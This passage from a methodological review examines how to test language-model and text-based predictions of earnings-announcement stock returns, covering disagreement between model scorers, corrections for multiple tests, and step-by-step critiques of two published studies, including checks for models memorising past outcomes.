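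An older model such as Llama-3.3-70B would provide about twelve seasons, or roughly 22,000 announcements at the same rate. For a newer model, the realistic options are to test only for large effects or to keep collecting live scores for several seasons.

### When models disagree about the same call

The choice of model can change a result even when the calls and the regression stay the same. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, September 2026) compared seven inexpensive models from different developers. Each model received the same prompts and scored managers' answers on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and climate risk. The answers came from 1,946 calls held by S&P 500 companies in 2024.

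The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. To measure how well the scores rank calls, Boustanifar and Mansouri split their variance into differences between calls, differences in how high each model scores overall, and a residual specific to each model and call. The reliability of an average over k models is:

reliability = call variance / (call variance + residual variance / k)

| Measure | Average rank correlation between models | Reliability of one model | Reliability of the seven-model average |
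|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Share of specific words | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The share of specific words had the worst agreement, even though its definition was the clearest. The models had to count names, dates, amounts and similar details, then divide by the text's word count. Some reported about a tenth of the true word count, and one reported more than twice the true count. Using the true word count raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.47, so ordinary code should do any counting that it can.

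Other disagreements came from different definitions. Managers discussed tariffs on Best Buy's November 2024 call. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75, while Qwen mentioned the same discussion but scored the call zero. The models' stated confidence did not help identify reliable scores. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, their average correlation fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48.

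When Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google, dated September 2026, the correlation between the two developers' scores rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for clarity and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words.

The disagreement carried over to returns. When the sentiment score was one standard deviation higher, the announcement return was 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points higher, depending on the model, and all seven estimates were highly significant. For climate risk, the estimates ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 points, and only Qwen's was significant. A researcher who had used only Qwen could have published a finding that the other six models do not support.

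Averaging several models' scores is a good remedy when the test depends on ranking calls, but the average can still be wrong because the models can share the same mistake. The average sentiment score had a correlation of only 0.29 with a standard count of positive and negative words, and the study does not establish which is more accurate.

### Correcting for repeated tries

Each additional model, prompt, return window or labelling scheme gives a worthless signal another chance to appear significant. Five prompts, four models, three windows and two labelling schemes make 120 tests. At the 5% level, about six would be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 99.8%.

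Holm's method limits the probability of any false positive to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. The next has to be below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. That result and all later ones count as not significant.

The seven climate-risk estimates show how it works:

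| Model | t-statistic | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −2.77 | 0.0056 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | Passes |
| Mistral | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | Fails |
| The other five | Between −0.46 and 0.87 | Above 0.38 | Not needed | Fail |

Qwen's climate-risk result holds if climate risk was the only measure the researcher meant to test. But Boustanifar and Mansouri ran 89 such regressions across all 13 measures, leaving out two series with almost no variation. Of these, 46 were significant at the 5% level before correction. After Holm's correction, only the strongest 12 remain significant, including all seven for sentiment. The next result needed a p-value of at most 0.00065, and Qwen's p-value for climate risk is far above that.

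Holm's correction relies on accurate p-values, but Boustanifar and Mansouri clustered standard errors by company, so shocks that hit several companies on the same reaction day could make some t-statistics too large. Holm's method can also miss real effects when many tests measure nearly the same thing. All seven estimates for corporate culture were positive and six were significant before correction, but none remained significant after correction across the 89 tests.

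It is usually better to choose one main test in advance, such as the average score from three named models, with one prompt, one return window and one measure of success. The researcher can use older announcements to make these choices, then save the plan with a timestamp before scoring the test set. Other versions can follow as checks, with a correction for the number tried.

The report should list every run on the test set, including abandoned prompts and models that gave no result, because Holm's method cannot correct for attempts that the researcher doesn't count. If the researcher tried 30 prompts, for example, the best one needs a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, so 0.01 is not enough.

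## Two published studies checked step by step

Two studies show how the checks work in practice. In *An Exploratory Study of Stock Price Movements from Earnings Calls* (2022), Medya, Rasoolinejad and colleagues used methods older than today's language models to link the wording of earnings calls to price moves. Wang had current language models bet on earnings announcements before companies made them.

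### What the 2010–2019 transcripts can explain

Medya and colleagues collected 152,483 transcripts and dropped more than a third because of missing data, leaving 97,478 from 6,300 companies. They do not compare the dropped transcripts with the rest, so the sample may contain too few companies that later failed.

The researchers trained classifiers on calls up to 2018 and tested them on calls from 2019. Doc2Vec, an older method, turned each transcript into an embedding. Three standard classifiers used these embeddings alone. A fourth method, StockGNN, added a graph neural network, which represents a transcript as linked neighbouring words.

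The main label compares closing prices on either side of the call:

label = 1 if S_d+1 > S_d−1, otherwise 0

Here S is the closing price and d is the day of the call. For a call on Tuesday, the window always runs from Monday's close to Wednesday's close, whenever the release came out:

| Press release | Call | What the window contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 16:05 | Tuesday, 17:00 | A day of trading before the release, then the announcement return |
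| Tuesday, 7:00 | Tuesday, 8:30 | The announcement return, then another day of trading |
| Monday, 7:00 | Tuesday, 8:30 | Two days of trading after the reaction day |

Ostrell's case is the first row, where the window return is 8.0% instead of 5.9%. Medya and colleagues call their task prediction, but the window opens before the call, so the test can only show whether a transcript explains a price move. The label also ignores the market's return, so many labels become 1 when the whole market rises.

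The table shows the 2019 results. Average recall is the mean of the accuracy on stocks that rose and the accuracy on stocks that fell, so always predicting the same direction scores 50%.

| Sector | Test calls | StockGNN, accuracy | StockGNN, average recall | Logistic regression, average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 2,100 | 63.8% | 54.4% | 54% |
| Healthcare | 1,734 | 60.6% | 60.8% | 58% |
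| Basic materials | 1,300 | 56.3% | 56.0% | 56% |
| Services | 2,181 | 56.0% | 54.5% | 57% |
| Technology | 2,397 | 55.0% | 56.2% | 60% |

StockGNN's accuracy for financial companies is 63.8%, but its average recall there is only 54.4%, probably because it predicted the more common outcome too often. Across the five sectors, its average recall has a mean of 56.4%, compared with 57.0% for logistic regression on the Doc2Vec embeddings, so the graph network brought no visible gain on this label.

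The link between wording and price moves is still solid. With 9,712 test calls, the standard error is about half a percentage point if the calls are independent. Even if shared reaction days doubled that error, 57% would be seven standard errors above chance.

Memorized outcomes cannot explain the result either, because the only component trained on outside text was GloVe, a set of word vectors published in 2014, five years before the test calls. Medya and colleagues do not say whether they also fitted Doc2Vec to the 2019 transcripts. If they did, the embeddings were influenced by the test year's wording but not by its returns.

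### Whether analysts' ratings already contained the signal

Medya and colleagues also asked whether analysts' recommendations were related to the price move. For 18,289 calls, they took the most common rating from the month before the call and added it to a logistic regression of the main label on six sentiment scores, such as the shares of positive, negative and anxious words. They then added indicators for sector and year.

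They compared the regressions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of coefficients, n is the number of calls, and L is the probability of the observed outcomes under the fitted model. The last column of the table shows the BIC divided by n.

| Predictors | Calls | BIC | BIC per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 18,289 | 25,185 | 1.377 |
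| Sentiment and earlier ratings | 18,289 | 25,201 | 1.378 |
| The same, plus sector | 18,289 | 25,271 | 1.382 |
| The same, plus year | 18,289 | 25,346 | 1.386 |
| The same, plus ratings from the five days after the call | 8,994 | 12,474 | 1.387 |

The earlier ratings appear to be related to the price move, although the BIC rises when they are added and Medya and colleagues conclude that they are unrelated. Each extra coefficient adds ln 18,289, or 9.8 points, to the BIC. Five rating categories need four coefficients, which add 39 points, but the BIC rose by only 16, so the ratings must have improved the fit by 23 points. If the ratings were irrelevant, an improvement that large would occur in roughly one sample in 10,000, assuming independent calls. However, if only three of the five ratings ever appeared as the most common one, the improvement would be small enough to be chance.

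The regression shows that the ratings do not account for the sentiment result. The coefficient on positive words was 0.27 with or without controls for ratings, sector and year, and the coefficient on negative words changed only from −0.43 to −0.42. But the most common rating is a crude summary of what analysts had done, and the regression leaves out their forecast revisions, their price targets and the stock's recent return. Separate sector and year indicators also miss shocks that hit one sector in one year.

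The last regression has a much lower BIC only because it has half as many calls. Per call, its BIC is slightly higher than the others. A coin toss, which needs no coefficients, has a BIC of 2 ln 2, or 1.386, per call. Its total for these 8,994 calls is 12,468, six points better than the regression. Medya and colleagues acknowledge the change in sample size but suggest that the later ratings may explain the price move better. Some of those ratings are probably reactions to the price move.

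The control for earnings is weak too. In a separate regression on 51,306 calls, Medya and colleagues included reported and expected earnings per share in dollars, without adjusting for the share price. Neither coefficient was significant, so the sentiment scores may still partly reflect the earnings surprise.

The same problem affects Medya and colleagues' comparison of text with numbers. A small neural network that used reported and expected sales and earnings did worse than the transcript-based model in at least 80% of cases. The comparison would have been fairer if they had divided the surprise by the share price. They also never tested whether adding transcripts improved the forecasts from sales and earnings, so their results don't show the transcripts' incremental value.

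### Labels that choose events by their outcome

Two further labels cover only some of the calls. The first covers calls where the price moved by at least 5% over the same window as the main label. The second covers calls where the stock beat its sector index on all five trading days after the call or on none of them.

Nobody can apply these filters in advance. Ma (2026) used a similar minimum-move filter on gold prices in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, but only to compare models offline. Ma warns that the filter changes the task to predicting direction given that a large move occurs.

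The 5% label keeps 2,682 of the 9,712 test calls, or 28%. If a model is right 60% of the time on these calls and 50% on the rest, its accuracy over all calls is 52.8%, which is the relevant figure for someone who does not yet know which stocks will move.

The five-day label keeps 657 test calls, or 6.8%, and 6.3% of the training calls. If each day were a coin toss, a stock would beat its index on all five days or trail it on all five in 6.25% of cases. The label therefore selects about as many calls as chance would, so there is little reason to think it captures a lasting reaction. It also starts at the close on the day of the call, so it includes the announcement return for companies like Ostrell that report in the evening, but not for those that report in the morning.

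The remaining test sets are very small, with 141 calls for financial companies and 87 for basic materials. StockGNN's accuracy in the financial sector was 58.2%, with a sampling error of about 4.2 percentage points. Medya and colleagues report a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points for StockGNN, but this only measures how much the result changed when they retrained the model, not the variation expected from a different set of calls.

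The choice of embedding size adds a further bias. The reported result is the best from embeddings of 100, 200 and 300 numbers, and the paper doesn't mention a separate validation set. If the three versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 0.85 standard errors above its true accuracy on average, which is 3.6 percentage points for 141 calls and 0.9 for 2,100. The real bias is probably smaller, because all three versions use the same calls and tend to make the same mistakes.

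### A corrected rerun

The data could support a much stronger test with these changes:

1. State the claim as explaining the announcement return. Find the time of each press release, assign the reaction day and subtract the sector index's return.
2. Keep every call, whatever the price did next. Report the calls with moves of 5% or more only as a secondary result.
3. Fit Doc2Vec and the classifiers on calls up to 2017, choose the embedding size on 2018 and test once on 2019. Then repeat the procedure with earlier test years, because 2019 is only one market.
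4. Fit one model on the earnings surprise, earlier analyst revisions and ratings, and past returns, then a second model that adds the text. Compare them on the same calls, and leave out ratings issued after the call.
5. Compare companies within each sector and reaction day, and cluster the standard errors by day and company.
6. Score each company's previous transcript as a placebo, to see how much of the result comes from lasting traits of the company.

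A claim about drift would need its own return window. A researcher could also replace Doc2Vec with a language model trained only on text up to 2018.

### Betting before the announcement

Wang tests whether models can forecast the announcement return. The sample covers 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026 up to early November. Of its 690 announcements, 92 appeared to come during trading hours. Wang removed these because their timing could not have been known in advance, which left 598.

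The agent decides at the close two trading days before the reaction day, buys or sells short at the next open, and exits at the close of the reaction day. For Ostrell, it would decide at Monday's close, trade at Tuesday's open and exit at Wednesday's close. If it waited until Tuesday's close to decide, its order would fill at Wednesday's open of 109, after the reaction. Deciding earlier means missing a day of news, but the stocks trailed the S&P 500 by an average of only 0.05% on that day.

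When it makes a decision, the agent can use headlines from the previous ten days, past returns, results from companies in the same sector, short-selling data and trades by company insiders. Not every version receives all of these. A separate program checked the saved inputs for all 690 events and found nothing published after the decision close.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses a simple trading rule to show why precise timing matters. The rule bought a stock after a headline about an earnings beat or a raised outlook, and sold short after a miss or a cut. On the 2026 data, it earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines to closing prices by calendar date. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang used publication times and traded at the next open.

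### The agents against five controls

The controls use the same announcements, prices and trading costs as the agents:

- buying every stock before its announcement, which earns any announcement premium
- following the stock's return over the past 20 days
- following the average reaction of companies in the same sector that have already reported
- a logistic regression on the numerical inputs
- a single call to the same language model, with headlines only

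Buying every stock earned 18.1 basis points more than the S&P 500 per announcement, after costs. The t-statistic was 0.86, which is well within the range of chance. The rule earned 71.2 basis points in 2020 and 4.1 in 2022, and lost 32.6 in 2026. At three times the assumed costs, it lost money overall.

Part of the 2020 gain comes from the choice of stocks. The 56 companies are among the largest today, and an equal investment in all of them gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500. That is a lead of about 7 basis points a day, so holding these stocks for any two days would have beaten the index by about 14 basis points on average, with or without an announcement. In a second test, on price falls after bad news, Wang subtracted the average return of the 56 stocks instead of the index return, and the number of results with a t-statistic of at least 2 fell from 14 to 4 out of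 88. The earnings test should use the same benchmark.

The main agent first summarises what investors expect, then summarises what competitors' results imply, and finally makes its decision using these summaries and the short-selling data. Four models ran it on all 598 announcements, once with the company's name and dates (named) and once without them (blind). The first two results columns give the return after costs. The last two compare the blind agent with two of the controls after removing exposure to the market and three common styles of stock. All figures are in basis points per announcement.

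| Model | Named return | Blind return | Blind agent minus buying every stock | Blind agent minus regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +5.7 | +1.6 | −11.0 | −24.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +16.2 | −1.2 | −12.6 | −26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +9.7 | +8.8 | −3.3 | −17.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +13.7 | +10.9 | −5.3 | −19.2 |

None of the differences was significant, and no named agent significantly beat a control. After Holm's correction for the five controls, the smallest p-value was 0.64. The agents mostly traded like the simplest control. Llama bought before almost every announcement, and 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's trades were purchases.

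The comparison with buying every stock is not quite fair. An agent can take a small position or none, and an announcement without a trade counts as a zero return, so the agent's return per announcement moves towards zero whatever its skill. The comparison with the regression is flawed because Wang trained the regression on every period except the one being tested. Its forecasts for 2020 therefore used data from 2022 and 2026, and only its 2026 forecasts could have been made at the time.

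Accuracy, which does not depend on position size, leads to the same conclusion. The agents forecast the direction of the return correctly 47.3% to 54.5% of the time. With 598 announcements, significance required 54.2%, and no blind agent reached it.

### What the names added

Removing the names affected Gemini the most. On announcements before its January 2025 training cutoff, the agent that saw the names earned 32.6 basis points and the blind agent earned 1.4. After the cutoff, the agent that saw the names lost 25.5 basis points per announcement, and its accuracy fell from 58% to 45%.

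| Gemini's three-step agent | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Named minus blind, in basis points | +30.3 | −22.0 |
| 95% interval | +16.5 to +46.2 | −44.9 to +0.2 |

Memory is the most likely explanation, but agents that saw real names may instead have bought more often. In Wang's benchmark of whole portfolios, such agents held more stock, and had more exposure to the market in 38 of 43 comparisons. Buying before announcements made money in 2020 and 2022, the periods tested before Gemini's cutoff, and lost money in 2026, the period tested after it, so an agent that bought more often would show the same reversal.

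The trade counts suggest that this effect is too small to explain the full 30 basis points. The named agent bought 325 times and sold short 59 times, while the blind one bought 330 times and sold short 126 times. The named agent's net purchases were higher by 62, about 10% of the 598 announcements. Buying every stock earned an average of 38 basis points in 2020 and 2022. If this tilt toward buying was the same in every period and every position was full size, it would explain about 4 of the 30 basis points.

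The other three models show no such pattern. Their named and blind three-step agents never differed by more than 7 basis points, before or after the cutoff.

Wang also tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna remembered past outcomes. Wang gave the model the ticker, sector and dates, but no news or prices, and had it estimate the probability that the stock would beat the S&P 500. The model was right on 59.2% of the 461 announcements before its February 2026 cutoff and 53.3% of the 137 after it. If it guessed at random whenever it had no memory of the outcome, 59.2% accuracy means it remembered about 18% of the earlier outcomes.

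The first figure is about four standard errors above 50%, which is strong evidence that the model had some information about those outcomes. The drop after the cutoff is much less certain, since 5.9 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. The model traded on 173 of the earlier announcements and none of the later ones, which is a clearer sign of a change after the cutoff.

The probe did better than any agent that read the news. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna's named agents gained almost nothing over its blind ones, so a model can remember outcomes without using them in a particular task. Wang did not run the probe on Gemini, the model whose named agent gained the most, so the evidence that a model remembered outcomes and the evidence that an agent benefited from remembering them come from different models.

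Agents also predicted large falls better when they were given company names. The best named agent had an AUC of 0.67 for falls of 5% or more, compared with 0.61 for the best blind agent and 0.62 for ranking stocks by their volatility over the past 20 days. Part of the gain from names could come from knowing which companies are usually volatile rather than from remembering a particular quarter.

### How far the result reaches

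Only 75 announcements come from July 2026 or later, after every model's cutoff. Buying before every one of them lost an average of 61.2 basis points per announcement. One of the 34 agent versions had a gain with a t-statistic above 2, based on 17 trades, but chance would produce about one such result. With 75 announcements, a model would need to be right more than 62.7% of the time to reach significance, so this test could only have detected a very large effect.

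Wang's full sample is also too small to rule out a modest but useful advantage, though it does rule out large gains for these agents on these stocks. The 95% interval for the advantage of Gemini's blind agent over buying every stock runs from −50.7 to +24.9 basis points. Detecting an advantage of 10 basis points with 80% power would take about 17,500 announcements at the same level of noise. That is 78 years of reports from 56 companies, or about nine seasons with as many announcements as Koijen and Levy's main sample (1,849). Wang's result also provides little evidence about smaller companies, whose prices may take longer to reflect news.

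Some of the events may not be earnings announcements. Wang dated each event by the first headline that reported a new earnings result, and required at least 45 days between events for the same stock. Fifty-six companies reporting four times a year would make 224 announcements, but the sample has 243 in 2020 and 242 in 2022. Removing events during trading hours leaves 217 and 212, which are plausible counts but could still include a few false events. The removed events were 13% of the total, while deHaan and colleagues found that only 2.2% of announcements in 2011 came during trading hours, so many of the removed events were probably late headlines.

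The agents also got the announcement date from these headlines rather than from a calendar saved at the time. This should matter little two days before the announcement, since most companies have confirmed their dates by then.

Each model ran only once in the earnings test, and Wang does not rank the models there. A single run is a poor basis for ranking. In Wang's portfolio benchmark, rerunning a model with a new random seed changed its return by an average of 5.2 percentage points, and the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

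The table applies the checks to both studies:

| Check | Medya and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| The claim matches the return window | Failed: the window opens before the call | Passed |
| Release times and reaction days | Failed: uses only the day of the call | Partly passed: dates come from headlines |
| Inputs public by the decision time | Failed in one regression, which uses later ratings | Passed for headlines and data; no archived calendar |
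| Past returns and simple baselines | Failed: no past returns | Passed |
| Prior analyst actions | Partly passed: most common rating only | Failed: no consensus or revisions among the controls |
| Sector and date effects | Failed: separate sector and year indicators | Partly passed: random stocks from the same sector, but not ones that were reporting |
| Company identity | Not reported | Partly passed: blind runs, but no test of whether models recognised the company |
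| Chronological split | Passed | Passed for the clean test; failed for the regression in 2020 and 2022 |
| Sample chosen without knowing the outcome | Failed for two of the three labels | Failed: today's largest companies |
| Memory of outcomes | Passed: word vectors from 2014 | Partly passed: probe on one model only |
| Standard errors that allow for shared days | Not reported | Passed |
| Placebo tests | Not reported | Partly passed: random stocks and a probe without news |
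| Enough announcements | Passed for the main label; failed for the five-day label | Failed for small effects and for the clean test |
| Correction for repeated tries | Failed: best of three embedding sizes | Passed for the main comparison |
| Trading costs | Not reported, and not needed to explain returns | Passed |
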